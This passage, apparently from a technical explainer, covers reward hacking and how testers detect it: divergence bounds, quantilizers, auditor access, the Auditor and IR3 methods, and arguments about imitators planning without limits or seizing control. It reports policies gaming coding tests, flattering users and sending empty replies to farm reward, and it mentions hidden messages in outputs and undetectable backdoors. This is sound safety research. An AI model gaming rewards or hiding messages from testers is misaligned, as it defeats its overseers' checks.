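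Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, but the Llama model had a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ of writing it. A policy that used it in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by about 0.02, a very small gain for the 13 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model it would add.

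This evidence comes from the scores of two older reward models, not their errors. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and the search covered only a small part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Over-optimisation also happens in practice even though these models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and true quality are not independent.

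Developers can remove the tail by clipping the reward model's scores to a fixed range, but clipping can create a new error because all outcomes beyond a limit get the same score. A trading agent, for example, has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both fall below the lower limit.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heavy tails using Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + chi-squared), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. They prove that above order 1, bounding the divergence bounds the gain in score for tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), for some θ above zero. The t⁻³ tail is heavier than that, but its variance is finite, so bounding chi-squared still bounds the gain, as the next part shows.

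They made the reward scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, because open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on those scores and judged it with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With orders 2 to 10, the score typically rose and levelled off.

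They found a similar contrast when the extreme scores came from training itself rather than from altering the scores. In that experiment, they trained a policy to find token sequences that fooled an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Part of the contrast may come from the strength of the penalty. They used the same multiplier for every order, and a Rényi divergence never gets smaller as the order rises, so higher orders penalised the same policy at least as much as lower orders did.

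### What a chi-squared limit guarantees

The previous sections showed that a policy's gain from reward-model error is the average of (w − 1) × e over reference answers. Chi-squared is the average of (w − 1)² over the same answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Since w − 1 averages zero, we can subtract the average error from e without changing the gain, which leaves

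gain from error ≤ σₑ × √χ²

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the error on reference answers. If σₑ is 0.2 and chi-squared is 0.25, the policy can gain at most 0.10 from error.

The bound can be exact. In the earlier example, where the policy learned to cite a source in every answer, w was 5 for the fifth of human answers that cite one and 0 for the rest, so chi-squared is 5² × 0.2 − 1 = 4. The error was 0.20 on answers with a citation and −0.05 on the others, which gives a standard deviation of 0.10 across human answers. The bound is therefore 0.10 × √4 = 0.20, which equals the policy's gain.

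A limit on chi-squared also bounds the gain when scores have heavy tails, provided their variance is finite. The standard deviation of the t⁻³ scores is about 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared of 0.25 can raise its average score by at most 0.43. At that chi-squared, the policy could move no more than one answer in two billion to a score above a million, which would raise its average by less than 0.001.

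Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality to guarantee improvement in the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy. Measure the policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations, and write g for its gain in proxy reward and G for its gain in true reward. Their theorem is

G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

for any policy that never does anything the base policy never does. To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the base policy. The combination R̃ − rR then has variance 1 − r², and the policy's gain in it is g − rG. By Cauchy–Schwarz that gain is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

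With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a chi-squared of 0.25, the square-root term is √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30, so the true gain is at least (0.50 − 0.30)/0.8 = 0.25. If chi-squared is 1, the square-root term is 0.60 and the bound is −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. For this correlation and proxy gain, the theorem guarantees an improvement only while chi-squared is below about 0.69. For runs with many steps, chi-squared must be computed between the two policies' occupancy measures.

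A chi-squared below 0.69 is hard to achieve for long answers. If a policy changes its choice of each word independently, 1 + χ² for the whole answer is the product of the values for each word. A chi-squared of 0.002 per word becomes about 1.7 over 500 words. KL adds across words instead of multiplying, which is one reason it stays small when chi-squared does not. Developers also have to estimate r from graded answers, and if the errors have heavy tails, a sample of ordinary answers will make the correlation look stronger than it is.

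### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Many different true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with the same proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve for that worst reward exactly and get the bound

G ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The true reward and the policy's departure from the base policy each split into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. Raising the proxy by g accounts for g² of the chi-squared, and in the worst case the rest of the departure lowers the true reward.

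In the worked case, g² and chi-squared are both 0.25, so their difference is zero and the guaranteed gain is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, compared with 0.25 before. With a chi-squared of 1, the bound is −0.12, so there is still no guarantee of improvement. Both bounds reach zero at the same chi-squared, about 0.69 here, so the sharper bound guarantees a larger gain but doesn't extend the guarantee to any additional policies.

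Liu and colleagues tested their method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose, tomato and chatbot tasks from the previous section. Their policies had higher worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy matching, and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours their method, which trains for the worst case. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their policies earned higher average rewards than the occupancy-matching policies, with less variation.

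One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in apprenticeship learning. It did best when the worst-case reward could depend only on those features. When the researchers allowed features missing during training, its performance fell, while the general version's performance hardly changed.

Their most useful finding for a tester is that longer training of the neural network that estimates w greatly reduced the policy's visits to situations that the base policy never reached. In the original occupancy matching, this network got only a few updates per round, so its estimates were poor and the policy still made those visits. More data helps slowly. The part of their error bound that depends on sample size shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

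### Capping the ratio with quantilizers

A developer can forbid large ratios instead of penalising them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that does this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as choosing at random from the top part of a base distribution, ranked by expected proxy reward. A 0.1-quantilizer based on people chooses among the top 10% of what people would do, picking each action in proportion to how often people do it. Each action is therefore at most 10 times as likely as it is among people, so the average of any measure of harm that is never negative is at most 10 times the average for people. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same cap earns more proxy reward.

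On the t⁻³ scores, the top 10% of answers are those above 2.15, and they average 3.2. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore raises the average score from 1.5 to 3.2, and at most one in 10¹⁷ of its answers scores above a million. Its total variation distance from human answers is 0.9, so it would fail any reasonable indistinguishability check. The policy that raised its average to 1,500 had a distance of 0.001 and would pass most of them. If the highest scores are the dangerous ones, total variation ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

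Best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers from a base policy, has a similar cap. The reward model can pick an answer only if it is among the n draws, so any answer is at most n times as likely as under the base policy.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on what the proxy leaves out. If the missing part of the reward can only be a loss, and that loss averages k in the human demonstrations, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q from it, or 0.1 when k = 0.01 and q = 0.1. No other strategy has a better worst case for the same cap. But if the missing part can also be a benefit of any size, the demonstrations may contain large harms and large benefits that cancel out. A quantilizer could keep the harms and drop the benefits, so only pure imitation has a guarantee in that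 case.

Even in the favourable case, going from imitation to a 0.1-quantilizer raises the possible hidden loss from 0.01 to 0.1, so the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.09 to improve the guarantee. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing beats imitation only when some fairly common actions do much better than average. It also warns against agents that maximise a mixture of proxy reward and similarity to people. Such agents tend to settle on one fixed action, and in a continuous space of actions this makes the ratio, and therefore the possible loss, unlimited.

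Carey tested quantilizers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a proxy that an optimiser could game. The optimisers gamed these proxies and got less true reward than the quantilizers. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

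Repeated choices weaken the cap, because an agent that quantilizes ten choices in a row at 0.1 can make a whole sequence up to 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly, and stresses that everything depends on the base distribution.

### How many samples a tolerance needs

A tester also has to measure advantages accurately enough for the tolerance to mean something. Suppose there are 1,000 tests, ε is 0.02, and the tester wants 95% confidence that every measured advantage is within 0.02 of its true value. It is enough for each test's average to be within 0.01 of the truth on both policy and people, which makes 2,000 averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is off by more than s with probability at most 2e^(−2ns²). The 2,000 chances have to add up to at most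 0.05:

2,000 × 2e^(−2n × 0.01²) ≤ 0.05

This gives n of about 56,000 answers from the policy and as many from people. Applying the inequality directly to each difference lowers n to about 26,500. Either way, the tester has to choose the tests before looking at these answers.

Adding tests requires few extra samples. By the first calculation, a million tests would need about 91,000 answers from each side. Tightening the tolerance requires many more. The original 1,000 tests need about 226,000 answers from each side at ε = 0.01 and more than 22 million at ε = 0.001.

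The calculation is quicker for a behaviour that people never show and that a tester can recognise on sight. If the policy does it with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in 3,000 answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. So 3,000 answers without the behaviour show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.1%. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day could still do it almost 1,000 times in that day. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million answers without the behaviour.

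The policy that scores above a billion once in a million answers would therefore pass a check of 3,000 answers 99.7% of the time. Estimating chi-squared from the same answers would not help. Unless they include one of the extreme answers, the average of w minus 1 comes out at about zero, although the true value is 10¹⁵. Chi-squared detects severe gaming in theory, but a sample can miss the answers that make it large.

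## What the tester can see and compute

A tester who only reads answers needs about three million of them to rule out a behavior that appears once in a million. A tester who can question the policy might find the behavior sooner by asking about situations likely to trigger it. A tester who can read the policy's code might not need to see an example of the behavior. What a match with human outputs shows therefore depends on the tester's access and on how much computation the tests can use.

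### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues use a medical board to illustrate four levels of access to a prediction program. At the first level, the tester sees only samples, and at the second, the tester also sees the program's predictions for them. The third level adds queries to the program, and the fourth adds its code. A policy's tester can have the same kinds of access, but Dwork and colleagues prove their results only for programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes.

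A tester who sees the policy's probabilities can detect overconfidence that the answers alone don't reveal. Suppose people answer yes half the time to each of a set of yes-or-no questions. The policy says yes 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, and no test in the class can tell from a question which half it belongs to. People and the policy both say yes half the time overall, so a tester who can't see the probabilities finds no difference. A tester who can see them can use a test that returns 1 when the answer is yes and the policy gives yes a 90% chance, and 0 otherwise. This test averages 0.45 on the policy's answers and 0.25 on people's, an advantage of 0.20.

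Queries let the tester change one detail at a time. If a coding agent deletes tests only when they take over an hour to fix, the tester can give it an easy and a hard version of the same task. But a newly invented question has no human answers yet, so the tester must either pay people to answer it or use a check that needs no comparison, such as whether a test file has disappeared.

### What it takes to pass

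A predictor with about s/ε² logic gates can pass tests built from s gates at either of the first two levels, however complicated the real process is. The correction algorithm described earlier builds such a predictor by adding one test per correction, and it makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections. With ε = 0.1, that is at most 33 corrections, so the predictor is at most roughly as large as 33 tests.

Queries make the same construction far more expensive. If a test asks the predictor q questions, the corrected predictor has to contain q copies of the old one to run that test. Each correction therefore multiplies the size by about q instead of adding s. With ten queries per test and 33 corrections, the size reaches about s × 10³³ gates. At the code level, the tests must also grow with the program they read. If d bits describe each patient and the tests' size is a fixed power of d, the general bounds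 are

queries: d^O(1/ε²)  code: d^(2^O(1/ε²))

where O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε². With that constant set to 1 and ε = 0.25, the exponents are 16 and 65,536.

Dwork and colleagues also prove, under an assumption about a well-studied problem, that no construction can avoid a large amount of computation at the upper two levels. The problem is counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to each other. They assume that counting the cliques of k points in a network of d points takes time of at least order d^(αk), for some fixed α above zero. If so, a population and a set of tests exist such that each test runs in time of about d³, but no predictor much faster than d^(αk) passes them all at ε = 1/(100k). Raising k therefore increases the time a predictor needs to pass without slowing the tests.

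The proof works because a test can use the predictor's own answers. The proof divides the population into groups whose outcomes are progressively harder to compute, but each group's outcomes can be computed from answers about the group before. A test can check an answer about the third group by querying the predictor on cases in the second and computing what the answer should be. A predictor that passes every test must compute the outcomes in the hardest group, which no test could compute without the predictor's answers.

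A fairly small predictor can pass every test of a given size while being wrong about the real process, if the tests use only samples. Tests no larger than these can detect the error if they can query the predictor. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of courts' risk scores should at least be able to query the program that produces them, not only see its past predictions.

The result is only suggestive for a policy, because the proof uses a specially built population. But testers can still use the method. A tester who can't solve a long problem can ask the policy to solve each part separately, then check whether its answer to the whole problem agrees with its answers to the parts.

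### How far queries get an auditor

Liu and Yang (2026) carried out an audit much like the medical board's in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict death or disability, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, so that a predicted risk of 50% became 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models without being told about the planted flaws. It could only submit patient data and read the predictions.

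The model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written by the researchers, who knew the three kinds of flaw, found all 24. The model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the tested model but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described nothing the researchers could find there. Access to the weights hardly improved the model's description of the two neural networks where the researchers tried this.

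These flaws were large, the subgroups held 6 to 13% of patients, and each patient was described by 25 variables. A chatbot has far more possible inputs, and a fault may appear in very few of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptographic constructions to show that a model can differ from a clean one in ways that no efficient query-based test finds.

Writers on AI audits generally want at least this much access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum, because it gives auditors concrete evidence about the particular system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for more. With the weights, auditors can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and train it further to see what emerges. Records of how developers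 built the model also help auditors decide what to test.

### What a weak tester lets through

More access helps little if the tests can't compute what determines the true reward. Suppose people write long mathematical proofs that are right half the time, and no test in the class can tell a right proof from a wrong one. A policy that writes only wrong proofs then passes every test, although its average true reward is 0 and people's is 0.5.

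Weak tests can also miss a lack of variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied image generators that learn by trying to fool a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell their images from real ones. They proved that a discriminator with p parameters can't distinguish the real distribution from one that contains only about

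m = c × p × ln(p/ε) / ε²

different samples. Here c is a constant, and the formula leaves out terms for how sharply the network responds to changes in its parameters. A discriminator with a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1 can miss the difference between all possible faces and a stock of about 100 million, before counting the constant and the logarithm. Doubling the network's size doubles the stock needed to fool it, or slightly more. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its size is what limits it.

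The proof uses the same reasoning as the sample-size calculation in the previous section. Suppose the task is always to write a short story, and the class contains 1,000 tests. A policy has a stock of 13,250 randomly collected human stories and repeats one of them at random each time. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a 95% chance that every test's average over the stock is within 0.02 of its average over all human stories. If so, the policy passes at ε = 0.02 even though it never writes a new story. A neural network can compute far more than 1,000 functions, but many are nearly identical. The number that differ enough to matter grows exponentially with p, and the necessary stock grows with the logarithm of that number.

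A random stock like this is unlikely to have a lower average true reward than people's stories, because R is one more function averaged over the same stories. The loss is in the collection as a whole, for example when thousands of customers receive the same story. To measure it, the tester has to compare stories with each other instead of reading them one at a time.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, designed a test that does so. It relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a sample of roughly √N will probably contain a duplicate. The test has four steps:

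1. Draw a sample of s images from the generator.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat. If duplicates turn up often, the generator probably has only about s² different images.

For the stock of 13,250 stories, a sample of about 136 has an even chance of containing a repeat.

Arora and Zhang applied the test to generators trained on photographs of celebrities. For two of them, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing near-duplicates, which suggests that each could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces. A third generator needed a batch of about 1,000, which suggests about a million. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so the generators had not simply memorised the data. In a rough experiment, variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's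 size before levelling off, as the theory suggests it might.

The test can mislead if a generator produces one image 10% of the time and is otherwise highly varied, though repeating an image that often would also be a fault. For text, the hard part is deciding what counts as a duplicate, since two stories can share a plot without sharing a sentence.

### A tester as capable as the imitator

In his 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger worried that an imitator might learn to plan as people do but with different goals. Jessica Taylor replied that imitating people is safe given a sufficiently strong tester. Taylor starts from a person who is corrigible, meaning that they don't resist correction. If an imitator of that person did resist correction, some of its actions would differ from the person's, and a tester could use those actions to tell the two apart.

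Even a weak tester would notice an imitator seizing control of an AI laboratory by force. For subtler plans, Taylor wants a tester that can read the imitator's internal states and is at least as capable as the imitator. Noticing a harmful plan should then be no harder than inventing it. She grants that this proposal still needs an argument that the tester judges correctly in new situations, and that the discriminators in ordinary adversarial training don't have access to the imitator's internal states.

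Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* illustrates the danger of relying on outputs. If people always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, a tester can easily notice by checking the solutions. But if people submit photos of cat drawings, an imitator could submit similar photos with hidden messages in them, and a tester who can't detect the messages can't tell the imitator from a person.

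Checking an output is often as easy as producing it, as with Sudoku, but Cao and Vempala mention a case where it isn't. A program can pick two large primes, multiply them and write out the product with its factors. A reader who sees only the product may be unable to recover the primes, even with as much computing power as the program had. Someone who watched the program work would have seen them. Examples like this support Taylor's requirement that the tester see internal states, because equal computing power is not enough for a tester who sees only the output.

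Even a larger tester can't always identify an imitation. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove that every random yes-or-no process has an efficient imitation that much larger tests can't distinguish from the real process by more than a fixed advantage. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) traces the idea to the code level of Dwork and colleagues' hierarchy, where the tests read the imitation's code and so have to be larger than it is. An imitation that passes all those tests also matches the real process, to within that advantage, on any harm they can measure, so the remaining danger is harm that even the larger tests can't measure.

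Krueger replied that he found it unrealistic to assume an idealised tester. He thought one might eventually be possible and was worth studying, but he did not expect it to be ready by any particular date. He was concerned with imitators that people might build in the coming decades.

Taylor's argument needs a tester at least as capable as the model, but the tests covered by Cao and Vempala's guarantee can be far smaller than the model. For passages of 50 tokens and ε = 0.1, their theorem allows the model to be about 25 million times as large as the largest test it is guaranteed to pass, up to a constant factor.

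### Reading the reward model's representations

Some recent methods give the tester more than the policy's answers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two networks against each other while keeping the reward model fixed. A language model called the Hacker learns to earn high scores without being caught. The tester, called the Auditor, takes the activations of the reward model's last layer before the score and learns to tell good answers from exploits.

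The Auditor needs labelled examples. For good answers, Beigi and colleagues use ones that human raters preferred and that also pass a separate check of quality. For exploits, they choose Hacker answers with a high value of

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap in score between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares two changes in the reward model's activations, from the rejected answer to the Hacker's and from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and is higher when their directions are more alike. S is therefore high when an answer gains a lot of reward but shifts the activations in a different direction than the preferred answer does.

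They then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy, multiplying each reward by the square or cube of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model.

| Measure | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user's wrong objection | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
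| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Games the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Passes held-out coding tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The policy kept nearly all the benefit of reward training with much less gaming, but it still gamed almost five times as many coding tasks as it did before training.

Another experiment compares three testers on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model. The reward model's scores for the two groups averaged 0.91 and 0.89, an advantage of 0.02. GPT-4, which read only the text, had an advantage of 0.44, and the Auditor, which read the reward model's activations, had 0.68. The activations therefore contained information about exploits that the reward model's final score left out and that GPT-4 did not find in the text.

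The Auditor's reliability seems to depend on the answers it judges. When it guided training, it wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of genuine answers and missed 5 to 9% of exploits. In a separate comparison, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 82% of the time on average, much less than those error rates would suggest. An Auditor trained on flattery also worked fairly well on excessive length, and vice versa, but transfer to or from coding was little better than guessing.

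The method requires a fixed reward model whose activations the tester can read. Beigi and colleagues warn that it can miss faults in the human preferences themselves. If raters reward flattery, for example, the Auditor may classify a flattering answer as genuine. The Auditor uses the reward model's activations rather than the policy's, so it differs from the tester Taylor describes and can't detect a plan that has not yet affected an answer.

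### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

A second method from the same group needs no access to the reward model. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy's answers before and after reward training to infer what the training rewarded. The method gives a neural network five answers to the same question, one from the trained policy and four from the earlier policy, and trains it to pick out the trained policy's answer.

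The network's learned scores estimate ln w, the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant for each question. As an earlier section showed, the ideal policy under the usual penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(R̃/β) and rescales. For such a policy, ln w equals R̃/β minus a constant for each question, so estimating w recovers the reward model's ranking of the answers to each question.

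The researchers tested this with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the real and reconstructed scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on about 91% of the top-scoring tenth of answers. The researchers also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. In 46 to 49% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the originals'. The researchers take this as evidence that the two are functionally indistinguishable.

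That conclusion depends heavily on one judge answering one question. In a comparison of recovery methods, the KL divergence from the original trained policy was 0.046 for the untrained policy and 0.024 for the new policy, which was trained on the reconstructed reward. That training closed only about half of the distance, even though GPT-4 had almost no preference between the answers.

The method finds exploits by breaking the reconstructed reward into a sum of simpler features and flagging those that add unusually much to the scores of answers already labelled as exploits. It flagged 22 features for excessive length, including ones for restating a point and adding needless caveats, and 19 for excessive caution. The flagged features ranked an exploit above an ordinary answer 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 68 to 72% for the reward model's own score. In the most successful repair, penalising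 these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

The reconstructed reward estimates R̃, which includes the reward model's errors, but it doesn't isolate e, which a test for gaming requires. That information comes from the labelled exploits, and the method needs about 100 to 500 of them. The method can therefore show how a known kind of gaming works and find more cases of it, but the researchers acknowledge that it is less suited to kinds nobody has anticipated. Several different rewards can also explain the same behaviour, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the policy has any goal of its own.

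## Situations the test did not sample

A tester averages every advantage over some collection of situations, so each guarantee so far holds only for situations drawn from the same source. Suppose a share q of the situations that a policy meets in use are of a kind the tester never sampled, and the rest come from the tested source. No test in the class has an advantage above ε on the tested kind, but on the untested kind an advantage can be as large as 1. Over everything the policy meets,

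advantage in use ≤ (1 − q)ε + q

With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.02, the bound is about 0.03. Reducing ε to zero would still leave 0.02 from the untested 2%. The tester usually can't measure q, because some of the untested situations have not happened yet.

This is a worst case. A policy that matches human outputs in every tested situation may well match them in others. Whether it does depends on what it learned from the demonstrations, and researchers disagree about what it is likely to have learned.

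### The argument from what people never do

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that untested situations matter little for the worst failures. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, which a tester could easily tell from a person. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so Cohen and Hutter expect them not to do this. They say anyone who claims otherwise should have to justify each step of the story with great care.

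One half of the argument is weaker because nobody has ever had the abilities of a very advanced AI system, so history doesn't show what a person would do with them. The other half, that people are unwilling to let humanity die out, depends much less on a lack of opportunity. Timing also matters, because a tester could easily recognise a takeover but would be too late to protect anyone if it had already happened. The argument therefore relies on the imitator extending ordinary human behaviour correctly to new situations.

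### A simpler rule with the limits left out

Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* gives a reason why an imitator might extend human behaviour wrongly to new situations. People plan, so a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn something close to human planning, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit.

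Suppose office workers look for the cheapest supplier of a part and give up after an hour, but in every recorded task they found it within the hour. The rules "search until you find the cheapest" and "search until you find the cheapest or an hour has passed" then predict their recorded actions equally well. If a learner halves a rule's starting weight for every extra bit in its description, and the time limit takes 10 bits to state, the learner gives the unlimited rule 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the true one. On tasks like the recorded ones, no test can tell a policy that follows the unlimited rule from the workers better than chance. On a task that takes more than an hour, the workers give up and the policy keeps searching.

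One recording of a worker giving up would eliminate the unlimited rule, because that rule gives the action a probability of zero. Testers therefore learn far more from tasks in which people gave up, ran out of money or settled for a worse result than from further tasks in which people succeeded easily.

Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He listed several counter-arguments, including that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that designers might restrict the learner to models that can't plan. He also noted that the same worry applies to imitating anything that plans over a long horizon, not just people. Imitating a base policy instead of people therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

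Cohen and Hutter reply to a stronger version of the argument, in which the imitator learns to pursue a goal optimally, and the optimal way to achieve almost anything begins with taking control of humanity. They make two objections:

- No human has ever behaved like that in any context. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell from a planner who would take over the world to be certain of finishing it. Every demonstration is therefore evidence against the dangerous rule.
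- A learner has to explain all of its data. A rule under which people act like people in most contexts, but optimally in a few special ones, is more cumbersome than a rule under which they act like people throughout.

They also consider the case where every demonstration happens to be optimal, but argue that people can't recognise optimal actions well enough to collect such a set.

The first objection is strong against the dangerous rule because that rule differs from people almost everywhere. The objection is much weaker against the supplier rule, which differs from people only when a search lasts more than an hour. Data is less able to rule out a rule that differs from people in fewer situations, and ordinary gaming is usually of this kind. A neural network also doesn't weigh all possible explanations at once. It could learn to plan early in training and learn people's limits later, so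 a tester should check the version that developers will release.

Cohen and Hutter claim only that pure imitators will probably not cause extinction. They see a serious danger in systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term. A chatbot trained on a reward model is not a pure imitator, and it can game that model without endangering anyone's life.

### A simple event that never occurred in the data

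*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, examines adding reward training to an imitator. It proves that in new situations the usual limit on KL divergence from the imitator can permit almost unrestricted pursuit of reward.

Their imitator is an idealised Bayesian predictor. It considers every computable model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Each model starts with a weight of 2^−length, where length is the number of bits in the shortest program for it, and the demonstrations then raise or lower the weights. The proof goes as follows:

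1. Take any model of the demonstrator, and choose an event that has never happened, such as the first message from a new kind of device.
2. Build a second model that copies the first until the event happens. From then on, it searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows that policy.
3. The second program is longer than the first by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward, the search procedure and one number that the search needs as an input. The second model's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first's.
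4. The event has never happened, so the two models have predicted every demonstration equally well. The ratio of their weights is still at least 2^−Δ, however many demonstrations there were.
5. The same construction works for every model. At least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts that, after the event, the demonstrator will pursue reward.
6. The imitator thus gives any sequence of the reward-seeking policy's actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the policy gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio is never above Δ bits, so its average, the KL divergence, isn't either.

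Suppose Δ is 20 bits. The imitator then gives the reward-seeking model a weight of about one in a million, and the policy can follow that model for the rest of the run with a total divergence from the imitator of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Over 10,000 actions, that averages 0.0014 nats per action. A real search program would need many more bits, but the total doesn't grow with the length of the run. Most of the divergence occurs at the start, because each reward-seeking action is evidence for the reward-seeking model and makes the imitator assign a higher probability to the next such action.

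The result fits Cohen and Hutter's objection to special contexts. A model in which people change their behaviour after one particular event is complicated, so it gets a tiny weight, and a pure imitator would act on it in about one run in a million. Reward training can make the policy act on it every time while staying within a limit of 20 bits. Before the event, the policy can copy the imitator exactly, so a tester who samples only earlier situations finds no difference between them.

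More demonstrations help little. They contain more events, so the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes more bits to describe, and Δ rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this slow growth to the experience of self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets and still constantly encounter unprecedented road conditions.

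Nobody can run the theorem's idealised predictor, and a neural network only roughly resembles it. The theorem shows that reward-seeking policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training will find one. The number the search takes as input is also hard to interpret. If that number has no short description, it could make Δ large.

Based on the proof, a tester might start with new events that have short descriptions, since those are the simplest triggers. Examples might be a date later than any in the data, an empty inbox, or a supervisor who stops replying. The list soon becomes unmanageable, because there are about a million possible 20-bit descriptions. A simulated event may also lack whatever triggers the policy in the real one.

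### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this effect in a language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, as both the imitator and part of the environment. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral writes the student's lines and the trained policy writes the teacher's. A small program scores how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the policy receives that score as its reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens.

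The researchers replaced the usual penalty with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation and built the network so that the policy could not exceed this budget. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it learned to earn much less reward than the others.

The policies with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty replies. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the scoring program gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation, and the rewards add up. The policies used much of their budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none. These policies also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.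 A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing or complete silence, but the policies with that budget used nearly all of it moving in the same direction.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and chose the better teacher and the more complex or unpredictable one.

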